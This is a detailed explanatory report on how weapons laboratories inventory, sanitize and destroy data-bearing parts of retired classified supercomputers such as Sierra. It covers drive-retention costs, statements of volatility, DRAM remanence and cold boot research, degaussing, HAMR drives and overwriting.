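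When choosing a vendor, the weapons laboratories consider how it would identify faulty parts. LLNL's *Proposal Evaluation and Proposal Preparation Instructions* (2020) made each bidder's plan for doing so one of the criteria for evaluating CTS-2 proposals. Bidders also had to explain how they would handle returns and restock spares.

A drawback of diagnosing faults on site is that any data stored on a part moves with it from the main machine to the diagnostic cluster, so the laboratory has to protect the cluster as carefully as the main machine. Los Alamos intends to store and inventory the diagnostic cluster and the spares itself, which should help.

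The Los Alamos terms also allow Triad to ask the vendor to replace parts early if a pattern of failures suggests that more will follow. If Triad did this for a common model of drive, the laboratory might have to remove thousands at once. Most would still work, so a thief could read them without a data-recovery firm.

### What it costs to keep the drives

The cost of keeping failed drives depends mainly on how many fail. If a file system has *N* drives, a fraction *f* of them fails each year, and a replacement costs *P*, a customer that must pay for every drive it does not return will spend *N* × *f* × *P* a year.

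Alpine, the retired Oak Ridge file system, had about 32,500 drives. Makers of large hard disks commonly advertise a mean time between failures of 2.5 million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so that works out at about 0.35 percent of drives a year. Operators of large fleets tend to see higher rates, often between 1 and 2 percent. The weapons laboratories do not publish their own rates or the prices they pay, so the following figures assume a rate of 1.5 percent and a price of $500:

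- **Drives failing each year:** 32,500 × 0.015, or about 490, which is more than nine a week.
- **Annual cost:** about $244,000.
- **Cost over five years:** about $1.2 million, for some 2,400 drives.

At the makers' advertised failure rate, the annual cost would be $57,000. At 3 percent, which is plausible for an ageing system or an unreliable drive model, it would be $488,000. Even that is small compared with the roughly $16 million it would cost to buy all 32,500 drives at $500 each.

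The gap between advertised and actual failure rates also matters for the stock of spares. At a failure rate of 1.5 percent, an average of about 19 drives would fail every two weeks. If failures are independent, the site would need about 30 spares to be 99 percent sure of lasting that long. A vendor that relied on the advertised rate would expect four or five failures and might stock ten drives, which would probably run out in the first week or so. Los Alamos sensibly makes the vendor correct its estimate at the vendor's expense.

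Many vendors sell an option that lets customers keep failed drives for an additional charge that doesn't depend on how many fail. Dell's is called Keep Your Hard Drive, and HPE's is called Defective Media Retention. For large systems, the charge is normally part of a negotiated quotation, so there is no standard price to compare with the $244,000.

On the same assumptions, a drive has a 1.5 percent chance of failing each year and costs $500 to replace, so the expected cost of keeping failed drives is $7.50 per installed drive per year. Over five years that comes to $37.50, or $450 for a server with twelve drives. A laboratory that pays less than this for the option to keep failed drives should save money on average. It might reasonably pay somewhat more, because the vendor would bear the risk of a bad batch. If 5 percent of the drives failed in one year, replacing them would cost more than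 $800,000.

The weapons laboratories seem to buy this kind of service. LLNL had CTS-2 bidders complete a separate price table for a "Blackhole Maintenance Service". The instructions do not define the term, but it most likely means that the laboratory keeps failed parts permanently. The form's title, "Price Increase Table", suggests that the service costs more than ordinary maintenance, though the bids are not public. If the service covers boards and processors as well as drives, it is probably much more expensive than a drive-only option, which would help explain why LLNL likes to return whatever it safely can.

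The price of a replacement may also change during a multi-year contract. According to LLNL, the laboratories were willing to let the CTS-2 vendor adjust prices for memory and possibly SSDs, but preferred not to allow this for hard disks.

These sums leave out the work of handling the drives. Destroying them adds little work, because a laboratory that grinds up a whole file system at the end of its life needs the equipment anyway, and five years of failures would add only about 7.5 percent to the number of drives to be destroyed. Storing and tracking them is the greater burden, because staff must log about nine dead drives every week for years, lock them up and be able to account for each one until it is destroyed.

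## Finding every part that can hold data

Besides its drives, a retired supercomputer has memory in many of its circuit boards, network parts and power supplies. A laboratory needs to know whether each kind of part keeps data without power and whether users' data could have reached it. Sierra is a good example because Livermore published much of its configuration.

### An inventory of Sierra

*Sierra ATS Update* (Bertsch, 2018) lists 277 racks for Sierra, of which 240 held compute nodes, 24 held storage, and 13 held network and other support equipment. According to LLNL, 4,320 of the machine's 4,474 nodes ran calculations, which leaves 154 for jobs such as handling logins, serving files and managing the system.

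The table works through the machine by type of part. "Destruction" covers the various methods that NSA approves for each medium.

| Part | Number in Sierra | Keeps data without power? | Can user data reach it? | What NSA accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-system disks | About 19,000 (estimate) | Yes | Yes | Destruction |
| SSDs in compute nodes | 4,320 | Yes | Yes | Destruction |
| Boot drives | Not published | Yes | Yes, for example in crash files | Destruction |
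| Firmware and management flash | Probably several chips per node | Yes | Not normally, but settings, passwords and logs can | Destruction |
| Network switches | 480 in compute racks, 9 larger core switches | Firmware and settings only | Only in passing | Destruction of the flash |
| Programmable chips | Not published | Some types | Rarely | Power removal for volatile FPGAs, otherwise destruction |
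| Battery-backed DRAM or SRAM | Not published | Until someone removes the battery | Sometimes | Power removal, with the battery out |
| MRAM | Not published | Yes | Possibly | Destruction |
| Main memory (DRAM) | About 69,000 modules | No | Yes | Power removal |
| GPU memory (DRAM) | 16 GB on each of 17,280 GPUs | No | Yes | Power removal |

The disk estimate assumes 10-terabyte drives, with a fifth of their capacity used for the redundant data that protects files when a drive fails. The memory module estimate assumes all 16 slots in each compute node were full.

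An inventory has to start from the machine as built, because the design can change after the contract is signed. While IBM was preparing Sierra, memory prices rose to more than double Livermore's projections (Morgan, 2017, *The Clever Machinations Of Livermore's Sierra Supercomputer*). Livermore halved the memory in each node and the number of core network switches, and used the savings to get 5 percent more nodes. An inventory based on the earlier plan would have listed switches that did not exist and missed about 200 nodes, each with its own SSD.

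Similar machines can also differ in which parts store data. Before Sierra arrived, Livermore installed three small test systems of the same general design. According to LLNL, every compute node in Ray, which was unclassified, had a 1.6-terabyte SSD, while Shark, the classified system, had none.

### Drives outside the file system

Most of Sierra's stored data was in its file system, which had 154 petabytes of usable space, according to Bertsch. This is consistent with the combined figure of about 175 petabytes for Sierra and Lassen if Lassen had about 20.

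The SSDs in Sierra's compute nodes added another 6.9 petabytes. They served as a "burst buffer", a fast place to put checkpoints before copying them to slower disks. Saving the full contents of every compute node's memory would take about 16 minutes at the file system's rated speed of 1.54 terabytes a second, but two or three minutes with all the SSDs writing at once. Each SSD could hold four complete copies of its node's memory, so a thief could get something useful from one, without having to find the right disk among 19,000.

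LLNL lists the burst buffer as a space that it purges, but here purging means deleting users' files, which doesn't sanitize the SSD. Sierra's login and launch nodes had the same SSDs, although users could not make much use of them, so the total number of SSDs was somewhat higher than 4,320.

Sequoia, Sierra's predecessor, had far more nodes but would have been simpler to search. Its IBM Blue Gene/Q compute nodes had no disks and sent their files over the network to shared storage. Livermore had to remove that storage and check the support equipment, but the 96 compute racks contained no drives.

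Boot drives, which hold a computer's operating system, are easy to overlook because users don't normally save files on them. But they could contain weapons data, because the operating system may write part of the computer's memory to the boot drive when it crashes, so that engineers can find the cause, or move data there when memory runs short.

The IBM server used for Sierra's compute nodes has two bays for disks or SSDs. Livermore kept the nodes' temporary files in memory, which suggests that it didn't put boot drives in those bays, but staff would still need to check each node.

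Results can also remain on drives that were never part of the supercomputer. Livermore's tape archive has a large disk cache so that users can retrieve recent files without waiting for a tape. *Level-2 Milestone 5589* (Shoopman, 2016) describes a replacement cache with 4,800 disks of 4 terabytes each, split between the classified and unclassified archives. The classified part had 9 petabytes of space and six of the ten racks, so it probably had about 2,880 of the disks. Livermore wanted files to stay there for at least six months. The 68 servers that ran the two caches also had their own hard disks for the operating system.

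The same archive was set up to keep two copies of files of up to 256 megabytes and one copy of larger files. The smaller files probably include many weapon input files. The inventory has to include the second copies, wherever the laboratory keeps them.

### What a statement of volatility contains

Drives are fairly easy to count because they are separate, labelled parts, though NSA warns that some SSDs and hard disks look alike and advises staff to check the model number. The memory on a circuit board may be a chip a few millimetres across among hundreds of components, and nobody can tell what it has stored by looking at it.

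Laboratories therefore rely on the manufacturer's statement of volatility. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for its PowerEdge XE8545 server has nearly 40 entries for non-volatile memory, although no one server would contain every part listed. The XE8545 is a reasonable comparison with a Sierra node, since the Ohio Supercomputer Center runs 24 of these servers with four Nvidia GPUs in each.

Many of these memories are harmless. A voltage regulator has settings from the factory, for instance, and a power supply has its own firmware. Others deserve more attention:

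- **Management controller:** 8 gigabytes of flash for firmware, drivers and diagnostic software.
- **Front control panel:** a small flash chip with the server's serial tag and a copy of its event log.
- **Trusted Platform Module:** 128 bytes for encryption keys.
- **Internal USB drive:** ordinary removable storage, of whatever size the customer installs, inside the case.

The entry for the RAID controller's backup flash is the most likely to mislead a reader. Dell answers "No" to whether user programs or the operating system can write to this chip in normal operation, but the controller can still copy users' data to it. The controller keeps data on its way to the disks in 4 gigabytes of volatile memory, and if the power fails, it copies that data to the backup flash. Pulling the plug to clear a server's memory could therefore save users' data permanently. Shutting the server down properly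 first should avoid this, because the controller then has time to finish writing to the disks.

Programmable chips also need care. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after it leaves the factory. A volatile FPGA loses its arrangement when the power goes off, but a copy remains in flash memory, and the FPGA reloads it at the next start. Some programmable chips contain both volatile working memory and non-volatile flash in the same package. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2016) for another server, the DSS 8440, lists one such chip, along with four flash chips for the switches that connect components inside the server.

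Statements can also contain mistakes. Dell's list for the XE8545 labels one chip's RAM as flash and its flash as RAM. An engineer would probably notice the error, but a technician sorting several thousand boards from a spreadsheet might not.

### Getting a statement, and doing without one

A manufacturer's statement normally covers only its own product, so a laboratory may need several for one node. Dell leaves out most optional parts, and its list for the XE8545 omits the GPUs, which are the main reason to buy the server.

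Many manufacturers don't publish these documents. In *Letter of Vloatility*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, Benny asked for statements on two network adapters from Mellanox, which made Sierra's network and now belongs to Nvidia. A representative confirmed that the adapters have flash for their firmware, but said Nvidia doesn't typically publish the statements there and told him to open a support case or contact a sales representative. Sierra had at least 4,320 Mellanox adapters, so it would be worth asking Nvidia for the statements before a batch of adapters left the site.

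A customer's request is more useful if it specifies what the answer must contain. DRior, who wanted to use an Intel product in a classified environment, asked on Intel's forum what type and capacity each memory had, whether it contained user data, whether users could access that data, and how to erase it securely. Intel answered by private message.

A laboratory would do best to collect the statements when it buys the machine. By the time Livermore retired Sierra, IBM and Nvidia had stopped making its chips, and the engineers who knew the boards might well have changed jobs.

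If staff can't identify the memory in a device, NSA tells them to ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility. NSA describes this statement as a list of the volatile memories, but that must be a slip or shorthand, since the laboratory needs to find the non-volatile ones. For devices that the manual doesn't cover, NSA asks people to send details to its Center for Storage Device Sanitization Research. The manual has no rule for cases where nobody can supply an answer, but the safe course is to assume that the part keeps data and destroy it as flash.

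### When cutting the power is enough

NSA accepts power removal as sanitization only for DRAM, SRAM and volatile FPGAs. Staff must remove any backup batteries and leave the device without power for at least an hour. After unplugging it, they should hold down the power button to drain the capacitors before they take it apart.

A server's management controller usually keeps running on standby power while the server is switched off but still plugged in. Batteries can also power components on a smaller scale, so removing Sierra's batteries before shredding may have improved security as well as preventing fires.

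NSA rejects power removal for every other type of RAM, and names MRAM, ferroelectric RAM, resistive RAM and NVRAM, a general term for RAM that keeps its contents without power. A chip labeled "RAM" may therefore still hold data after it is unplugged. Although MRAM stores data magnetically, NSA tells users to treat it as a solid-state device, which means disintegrating or incinerating it rather than degaussing it.

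### How DRAM loses its contents

A DRAM cell stores one bit in a tiny capacitor, which is either charged or uncharged, and uses a transistor as a switch. Even when the transistor is off, charge leaks through it and into the surrounding silicon, so the memory system has to read and rewrite every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds.

In a simple model, the voltage on a charged cell falls exponentially once this refreshing stops:

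*V* = *V*₀ × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *V*₀ is the starting voltage, *t* is the time since the last refresh, and *τ* is a constant that depends on the cell and its temperature. The chip can no longer read the cell correctly once the voltage falls to about half of *V*₀, after roughly 0.7*τ*. Manufacturers choose the refresh interval to protect the leakiest cells in a hot chip. Most cells keep their charge much longer, so a module can still hold a lot of data several seconds after the power goes off.

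In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman and colleagues (2008) measured how long computer memory retains data after it stops being refreshed. They filled the memory of six computers with a pseudorandom pattern, stopped refreshing it for different periods, and counted the bits that had changed. About half the bits in such a pattern already match the value to which their cells decay, so an error rate of 50 percent means that none of the data is left. At normal operating temperatures (about 25°C to 44°C), the fastest module reached that point in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in about 35 seconds. The newer computers generally lost data faster.

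Cooling memory modules made them hold data much longer without power. Halderman and colleagues sprayed modules with an upside-down can of compressed-air duster, which cooled them to about −50°C, and found that fewer than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. Another module lost only about 0.17 percent of its bits after an hour in liquid nitrogen, outside any computer. An attacker could therefore cool the memory in a running laptop, move it to another machine and search it for encryption keys.

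*On the Practicability of Cold Boot Attacks* (Gruhn and Müller, 2013) reproduced the attack on the two older generations of DDR memory but could not reproduce it on DDR3. *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (Yitbarek et al., 2017) later found that DDR3 and DDR4 modules chilled to about −25°C kept roughly 90 percent or more of their data for the few seconds needed to move them. It also showed how to undo the scrambling that Intel's processors applied to data in DDR4, the type of main memory in Sierra. Intel had introduced scrambling mainly to reduce electrical noise.

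### Is an hour long enough?

An hour without power is ample at room temperature. The slowest module in the 2008 experiments lost all its data in about a hundredth of that time. That module was warm, and a board in a cool machine room would lose its data more slowly. As a rule of thumb, leakage halves for every 10°C of cooling. If the module took 35 seconds at 44°C, it would take about three minutes at 20°C, and an hour is still nearly 20 times as long.

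By the same rule, data would last the full hour only if the module were about 67°C colder, at around −23°C. The liquid nitrogen result shows that an hour is not enough for a deliberately frozen module, and NSA's manual doesn't set a minimum temperature. But an attacker would have to reach the memory within seconds of the power going off, inside a guarded building, and then keep it cold. An insider able to do that could probably find an easier way to copy the data. The hour is meant for routine disposal, and a node waiting for removal would normally be unplugged for much longer.

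Some manufacturers recommend far shorter periods. In a statement for hardware made by Supermicro, Nutanix recommends removing mains power for two seconds to clear the management controller's memory. Even the fastest module that Halderman and colleagues tested took slightly longer than that to lose everything. A laboratory shouldn't accept two seconds as sanitization, though it may well be enough to reset the controller.

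SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit rather than a capacitor. The circuit holds its value while powered and usually loses it quickly afterwards, though cold can delay the loss. *Low Temperature Data Remanence in Static RAM* (Skorobogatov, 2002) tested the common belief that SRAM contents freeze in place only below −20°C, and found that this was no longer reliable for modern chips. An hour without power at room temperature should still be more than enough for the data to disappear.

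### Traces that outlast the charge

Storing the same value for a long time can physically alter a chip. This effect, called imprinting, remains after the power is turned off, and waiting doesn't remove it. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) describes several causes. For example, fast-moving electrons can become trapped in a transistor's insulating layer and change the voltage at which the transistor switches, and a steady current can gradually move metal atoms along a wire. In principle, someone with suitable laboratory equipment could measure these changes and work out what a cell used to hold.

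*Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) describes a bank's security module whose SRAM had held the same master keys for years. When the module was switched on again, about 90 percent of the relevant bits started up with the values of the old key, which was enough to reconstruct the rest.

Data from a weapons simulation would be much harder to recover. The simulation constantly changes most of its working data, different jobs use the same cells, and the operating system places data at different physical addresses from one run to the next. Any imprint would tend to be a mix of many values. Gutmann advised against leaving keys in the same cells for long, and on a busy supercomputer most data is moved or overwritten often anyway. The data most likely to leave an imprint are those that stay in place, such as parts of the operating system, which aren't secret.

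NSA's definition of sanitization covers any known recovery technique, so by accepting power removal for DRAM and SRAM, the agency implicitly judges that imprinting does not allow useful recovery from them. The public evidence supports that judgement for simulation data, but the support is weaker for a value that stayed in one place for years, like the bank's key.

### Memory on GPUs

Each of Sierra's GPUs had 16 gigabytes of HBM2, a form of DRAM stacked in layers and mounted in the same package as the processor. NSA's manual doesn't mention HBM, but HBM cells store charge the same way as other DRAM, so the power-removal rule should apply. The best-known remanence experiments used ordinary memory modules, so the case for applying the rule to HBM rests more on physics than on direct measurement. HBM is also harder to steal while frozen, because nobody can unplug it from one GPU and fit it to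 another.

GPUs have some non-volatile memory. Nvidia's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo* describes the InfoROM, an on-board memory that stores device information such as error counts. Nvidia's *Dynamic Page Retirement* explains that when a GPU of Sierra's generation detects an uncorrectable error in its main memory, the driver records the error's address in the InfoROM and stops using that area of main memory. On newer GPUs, according to Nvidia, the hardware permanently replaces the faulty row of memory cells with a spare.

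An adversary would learn almost nothing about a warhead from a list of faulty addresses. The faulty cells aren't a problem either because, unlike a bad sector on a hard disk, a faulty row of DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off. But NSA's definition of sanitization includes removing activity logs, and a strict security officer might count an error history as one.

Nvidia sells a service for customers who would rather not rely on this reasoning. *Media Retention Services* (2020), for its DGX A100 computers, offers one plan that lets customers keep failed SSDs and a "comprehensive" one for failed media more generally. Its stated reason is that sensitive data may remain in system memory. The service is good evidence that some customers worry about returning such parts, but not that anyone has recovered data from a GPU that had been unplugged for an hour.

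### Why shred a board whose memory is empty?

Livermore could have cleared Sierra's main memory and GPU memory by leaving the nodes unplugged while it dismantled the machine. It sent the boards and processors for shredding anyway. Scrap value may be part of the reason, as it was for Titan, but there are also security reasons to shred them.

A board with empty DRAM still has its non-volatile chips. To release the board intact, the laboratory would have to identify every one of these chips, decide which could hold sensitive data, and clear or remove those. It might do the analysis once for each board model and apply the results to thousands of copies, but manufacturers sometimes substitute components during production, so two boards with the same model number may have different chips.

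Destroying all non-volatile memory also leaves a server unusable, because it can't start without its firmware flash. The PRObE project reused unclassified Los Alamos clusters, but Andree Jacobson of the New Mexico Consortium told Route Fifty that it could "never receive any storage", including hard drives and flash memories. The boards must still have had their original firmware chips or replacements, because PRObE's researchers ran software on them.

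Shredding is also easier to check. An inspector can see that a board is in pieces, but can't tell by looking whether a memory module has been unplugged for an hour or a second, so somebody has to record when the power went off and confirm that the batteries were out.

Coarse shredding doesn't replace the inventory, because small flash chips can survive it. If a board's flash might hold sensitive data, staff need to remove the chip before shredding the board, or put the whole board through a machine that NSA has approved for solid-state devices.

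## Destroying hard disks and tape

Most of the data a classified supercomputer leaves behind is on hard disks and tape. Both store data magnetically, and NSA accepts three broad ways of destroying it: exposing the medium to a strong magnetic field, cutting it into particles by machine, and burning it. Which of these works depends on how the medium stores its bits, and disk makers keep changing that.

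### How a disk holds a bit

A hard disk contains a stack of platters, which are smooth discs of aluminium or glass with a magnetic film on each side. The film consists of metal grains about 8 nanometres across, and each grain acts like a bar magnet that points either up or down. The drive's head writes data by applying a field strong enough to turn the grains passing beneath it, and reads data by detecting the boundaries where the magnetization changes direction. In the simplest scheme, a boundary stands for a 1 and its absence for a 0. Tape works in much the same way, but its magnetic coating is on plastic film and its bits are far larger.

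At 1 terabit per square inch, a typical density for a large recent drive, a bit covers about 645 square nanometres, which is room for around ten grains. Packing in more bits requires smaller grains, and small grains are unstable because heat alone can flip them. The average time before a grain flips by itself is roughly

*t* = *t*₀ × e^(*KV*/*kT*)

where *V* is the grain's volume, *K* is the energy per unit volume that holds its magnetization in place, *kT* is the thermal energy, and *t*₀ is about a billionth of a second. If *KV*/*kT* is 60, the grain lasts billions of years. Halve its volume without changing anything else and it lasts about three hours.

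Manufacturers compensate by choosing materials with a higher *K*. This also raises the coercivity, the strength of the opposing field needed to reverse the material's magnetization. Denser disks are therefore harder to erase, and each fragment also holds more data.

### What NSA accepts

NSA's 2026 manual and the accompanying equipment lists set requirements for destroying hard disks and tape. Staff must first remove any labels or markings that show what the device was used for.

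| Medium | Degaussing | Disintegration | Incineration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard disk | Yes, then deform the platters | To 2 mm or less | Above 670°C |
| Hybrid drive (disk plus flash) | Only after removing the circuit board, which staff destroy as flash | Whole drive, to 2 mm or less | Above 670°C |
| HAMR drive | No | No | Above 670°C |
| Tape | Yes | To about 2 mm | Above 650°C |

Degaussing magnetizes all the grains in the same direction or in random directions, which erases the boundaries between bits. It also erases the marks the head uses to find its position, so the drive no longer works.

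Bending a platter does not change its magnetic grains, but it stops anyone from spinning the platter under a head, which needs a surface flat to within a few nanometres. Hughes and Coughlin, in *Tutorial on Disk Drive Data Sanitization*, call simple bending highly effective, particularly in an emergency. The NSA counts bending as sanitization only if staff have degaussed the disk first. It does not explain why a properly degaussed disk also needs bending, though inspectors can confirm bending by eye, unlike degaussing.

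Disintegration also leaves the magnetization intact, and relies on the pieces being too small and mixed up to be worth reading. Incineration destroys the magnetic film. NSA gives no reason for choosing 670°C for hard disks, but aluminium melts at 660°C, so an aluminium platter would not survive. The plastic in tape burns at much lower temperatures than the 650°C NSA specifies for it.

Laboratories have fewer ways to destroy hard disks in practice than the rules allow. In April, NSA (2026) listed 20 current models of disk deformer, each able to bend, punch or crimp every platter in a drive within 30 seconds, and three discontinued models that remain approved. It listed no hard disk disintegrators. A federal rule limits agencies to listed equipment, so a laboratory setting up a destruction line then could not have bought an approved disintegrator for its disks, though it might have been able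 to keep using one it already owned. Otherwise it had to degauss and deform its disks or burn them.

### How strong a degausser has to be

A field equal to the coercivity reverses only some of the grains, since some resist more than others. According to Gutmann's *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996), which shaped much of the later argument about erasing disks, a disk head needs a field about a third stronger than the coercivity just to record a usable signal. Gutmann estimated that making recovery uneconomic would take a field about five times the coercivity.

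The first four rows below use Gutmann's coercivity figures, and the last two give approximate values for current technology. Coercivity is in oersteds. Manufacturers usually rate degaussers in gauss, and a field of one oersted in air corresponds to one gauss.

| Medium | Coercivity (oersteds) | Five times that |
|---|---|---|
| Half-inch tape, 1990s | 300 | 1,500 |
| DAT backup tape, 1990s | 1,500 | 7,500 |
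| Hard disks, 1980s | 900–1,400 | 4,500–7,000 |
| Hard disks, 1990s | 1,400–2,200 | 7,000–11,000 |
| Ordinary hard disks now | About 5,000 | 25,000 |
| HAMR disks | 30,000 or more | 150,000 or more |

In 1996 no commercial degausser could fully erase a DAT tape. Gutmann mentions a former Pentagon site manager who used a 2.5-megawatt Navy research magnet on a 14-inch disk for a minute and a half, which bent the platters.

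Commercial degaussers are now much stronger. New Equipment Digest's *Hard Drive Degaussers and Crushers Meet NSA Data Destruction Standards* describes an NSA-listed Intimus model that produces 20,000 gauss, four times the coercivity of an ordinary modern disk. Research that Gutmann cites put the loss through an aluminium drive case at about 2 decibels, or a fifth of the field, which would leave 16,000 gauss at the platters.

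So NSA evidently accepts less than Gutmann's multiple of five. That is not necessarily a weakness, because the multiple was a rule of thumb and NSA tests the result. NSA (2020) rated each degausser by the coercivity of the media it could securely erase, rather than by its peak field. The field's direction also matters. Older disks had grains that lay flat along the track, and Hughes and Coughlin warned that degaussers designed for them might not erase newer disks, whose grains stand upright.

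Data can also become harder to erase with age. Gutmann reports that a pattern stored on a disk or tape for years may be several decibels harder to erase than a fresh one, and that warm storage has a similar effect on some tapes. A laboratory's tape archive is the obvious place to find such data.

### Why staff test the degausser before every session

NSA requires a test before each session because a degausser can weaken without any outward sign. Permanent-magnet models, the kind Livermore reportedly used on Sierra's drives, lose strength for good if they are dropped or get hotter than 120°F (49°C). A closed lorry could get that hot in a New Mexico summer. Electronic models, which send a pulse of current through a coil, wear out gradually with use. If the test shows a weak field, staff have to call the manufacturer, and NSA forbids them to open the machine.

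Plugging in a degaussed drive to see whether it still works is not a reliable test of erasure, because a weak field can damage the positioning marks enough to stop the drive while leaving traces of the data. In one experiment that Gutmann describes, researchers erased a disk with its own write head at far more than the normal current. The head could no longer detect the old pattern, but the researchers could still detect it with a magnetic force microscope, which moves a fine magnetic tip over a surface and measures the force on it at each point.

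### Flash on the circuit board

A hybrid drive has both platters and flash memory. The flash is usually on the circuit board attached to the outside of the case, and it holds data that the computer uses often or that has not yet been written to the platters. Degaussing doesn't erase flash, so a technician who degausses a hybrid drive correctly could still send readable data out of the building.

NSA treats any laptop disk made after 2005 and any enterprise disk made after 2012 as a possible hybrid, which contains flash memory. Sierra's file system dates from about 2018, so all of its roughly 19,000 disks would have fallen into that group. Staff can check each model with the manufacturer, which is quick if the file system uses only a few models. If they can't rule out flash, they have to remove each disk's circuit board and destroy it separately. At two minutes a disk, that would add more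 than 600 hours of work for a system of Sierra's size.

### HAMR drives

In heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), a laser in the head heats a tiny spot on the platter for about a nanosecond. The heat lowers the spot's coercivity enough for the head to write, and the grains' magnetization locks in place as the spot cools. Manufacturers adopted HAMR because the best materials for write heads can't produce much more than 24,000 gauss. That field is too weak to flip the grains without heat, and so is the field of a 20,000-gauss degausser.

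Hughes and Coughlin foresaw the problem in about 2007, before anyone could buy such a drive. They wrote that producing a magnetic field strong enough to erase one at room temperature might be impossible or impractical, and that owners might have to destroy the drives physically.

NSA's manual approves only incineration. It allows for other methods if NSA adds them to its equipment lists, but the April 2026 list of disk destruction machines also gave only incineration. Heat works because every magnetic material loses its magnetic order above a temperature called the Curie point, which is below 500°C for the iron-platinum alloy in HAMR disks. Incineration at 670°C therefore works on these disks even though their platters are generally glass, which would not melt away at that temperature as aluminium does.

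NSA accepts cutting ordinary disks into 2 mm pieces in principle, but it rules this out for HAMR drives for reasons that are less clear. Current HAMR platters hold perhaps one and a half to two times as much data per square inch as the best ordinary ones, which seems too small a difference to explain the rule. NSA may not have tested a cutting machine on them yet.

The 2026 edition of the manual replaced one from December 2020, when Seagate was only starting to ship HAMR drives to selected customers. A laboratory that equipped itself in 2020 would have bought a degausser and a crusher for ordinary magnetic disks. NSA now warns that no single approach suits all hard disks and that some formerly acceptable methods are no longer sufficient. The older equipment still works on old drives, but a site whose next file system uses HAMR drives will need access to a furnace. If the furnace is off site,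 the drives will have to travel with their data intact or protected only by encryption or an overwrite.

Staff also have to identify HAMR drives before destruction begins, because the first step of the procedure is to remove the labels. NSA says that any disk made after 2020 may be a HAMR drive and tells staff to look for a laser safety statement on the label. The wording it gives for drives sold in the United States cites a notice of 21 February 2023, so a drive made in 2021 or 2022 can't have left the factory with that text. The model number is a safer guide for those drives.

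### Would overwriting be enough?

The Energy Department's 2008 manual accepted overwriting as a way to purge a disk, but the NSA does not accept it for any medium. Engineers have argued for decades about whether anyone can recover overwritten data, and most of the argument stems from Peter Gutmann's 1996 paper "Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory."

He gave two reasons to think so. The first is that a write does not completely cancel the earlier data. If a fully written 1 has a nominal strength of 1, a 1 written over a 0 might come out at 0.95 and a 1 written over another 1 at 1.05. The drive reads both as 1, but someone who recorded the raw signal with a good oscilloscope could subtract the ideal signal and find the older data in what was left. The second is that a head never returns to exactly the same line, so thin strips of old data survive along the edges of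 the track, where a magnetic force microscope might pick them up.

Gutmann proposed 35 overwrites, starting with four passes of random data, then 27 of fixed patterns designed for the encoding schemes of the day, then four more of random data. He noted in the same paper that recovery would be much harder on the newest drives, which needed heavy signal processing to read even their current data, and that random data would work about as well as anything on them. Many users overlooked this, and in *Re: Destroying confidential information from database*, Gutmann (2009) complained that people treated the 35 passes as "a kind of voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits". He wrote that no drive needs all 35 because no drive uses all of those encodings, and that on a recent drive anyone was unlikely to recover more than perhaps a single earlier layer.

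Others doubted that anyone had ever read overwritten data. *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?*, an essay on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research, accepts that overwritten bits might sometimes be observable, but points out that none of the sources Gutmann cites claims to have read the old data in an overwritten sector.

Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested the idea in 2008 by examining overwritten disks with a magnetic force microscope. On older drives that had been in ordinary use, they could identify the previous value of a bit about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. At that rate, the chance of recovering all eight bits of a byte is 0.56⁸, or just under 1 percent, and the chance of recovering a four-byte number is about one in 100 million.

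That calculation somewhat overstates the case against recovery, because an analyst doesn't need every bit to be right. A page of text with 5 percent of its bits wrong might still be legible after some work, and repeated or predictable data would help to correct the errors. A fairer measure is how much information each reading provides. At 56 percent accuracy, each bit read provides about 0.01 bits of information. This is too little to be useful for most purposes, since an analyst would have to read at least a hundred different bits to gain one bit of information.

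Cohen (2012), in *The Science of Digital Forensics*, quotes a stronger conclusion from the same tests, that the chance of recovering any data after a single pass over a new drive is below 0.01 percent. He restates this as a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting any given bit right, which can't be correct, since guessing at random would be right half the time. More usefully, he asked on several forensics forums for an example of somebody recovering overwritten data from a hard disk, and nobody produced one.

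Government bodies reached a similar view. Cohen quotes NIST's 2006 guidance that one overwrite protects most disks made after 2001 against both laboratory attack and ordinary software. Hughes and Coughlin report that the NSA approved single-pass overwriting after tests at the University of California, San Diego, showed that further passes erased nothing more. This does not rule out a secret recovery technique. Gutmann suspected that intelligence agencies understated the requirements in their public guides so that they could keep reading other people's disks. Still, the public evidence strongly suggests that one complete overwrite is enough for the sectors it reaches.

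Overwriting a disk misses its bad sectors, because the drive substitutes a spare for each sector it retires and leaves the old data in place. Cohen quotes an older Defense Department guide's instruction to degauss or destroy any disk with tracks that users cannot overwrite. If each of Sierra's 19,000 disks had ten retired sectors of 4 kilobytes, a perfect overwrite of the whole file system would leave nearly 800 megabytes behind. A description of a weapon might need only a few kilobytes.

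Hughes and Coughlin proposed using Secure Erase, a command built into most consumer disks since 2001, which makes the drive overwrite its retired sectors along with everything else. But when they wrote, the command was optional for the SCSI family of drives that large systems tended to use, and none of those they tested had it. A drive that has already failed can't run the command even if it has it.

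Secure Erase also requires the owner to trust the drive's own software. Gutmann found that some drives, when told to format themselves, reported success at once without doing anything, and that others only read the disk. One popular model ignored every write if the software set a particular option. Reading the disk back afterwards is a reasonable check on the sectors that software can see, but not on the rest. A degausser is a separate device that staff can test with a meter, and it treats every part of the platter alike, whether or not the drive works.

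Time is a smaller objection to overwriting. Overwriting a 10-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about 14 hours, and a file system can overwrite thousands of disks at once. All 35 of Gutmann's passes would take nearly three weeks. A laboratory could sensibly do a single pass before removing the drives, in case one went missing on the way to the degausser.

### How much data fits on a fragment

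NSA limits disk fragments to 2 mm along their longest edge. A 2 mm square has an area of 0.0062 square inches. At 1 terabit per square inch, one side of it holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes, and the other side holds the same amount. That is about the capacity of all the retired sectors in the example above.

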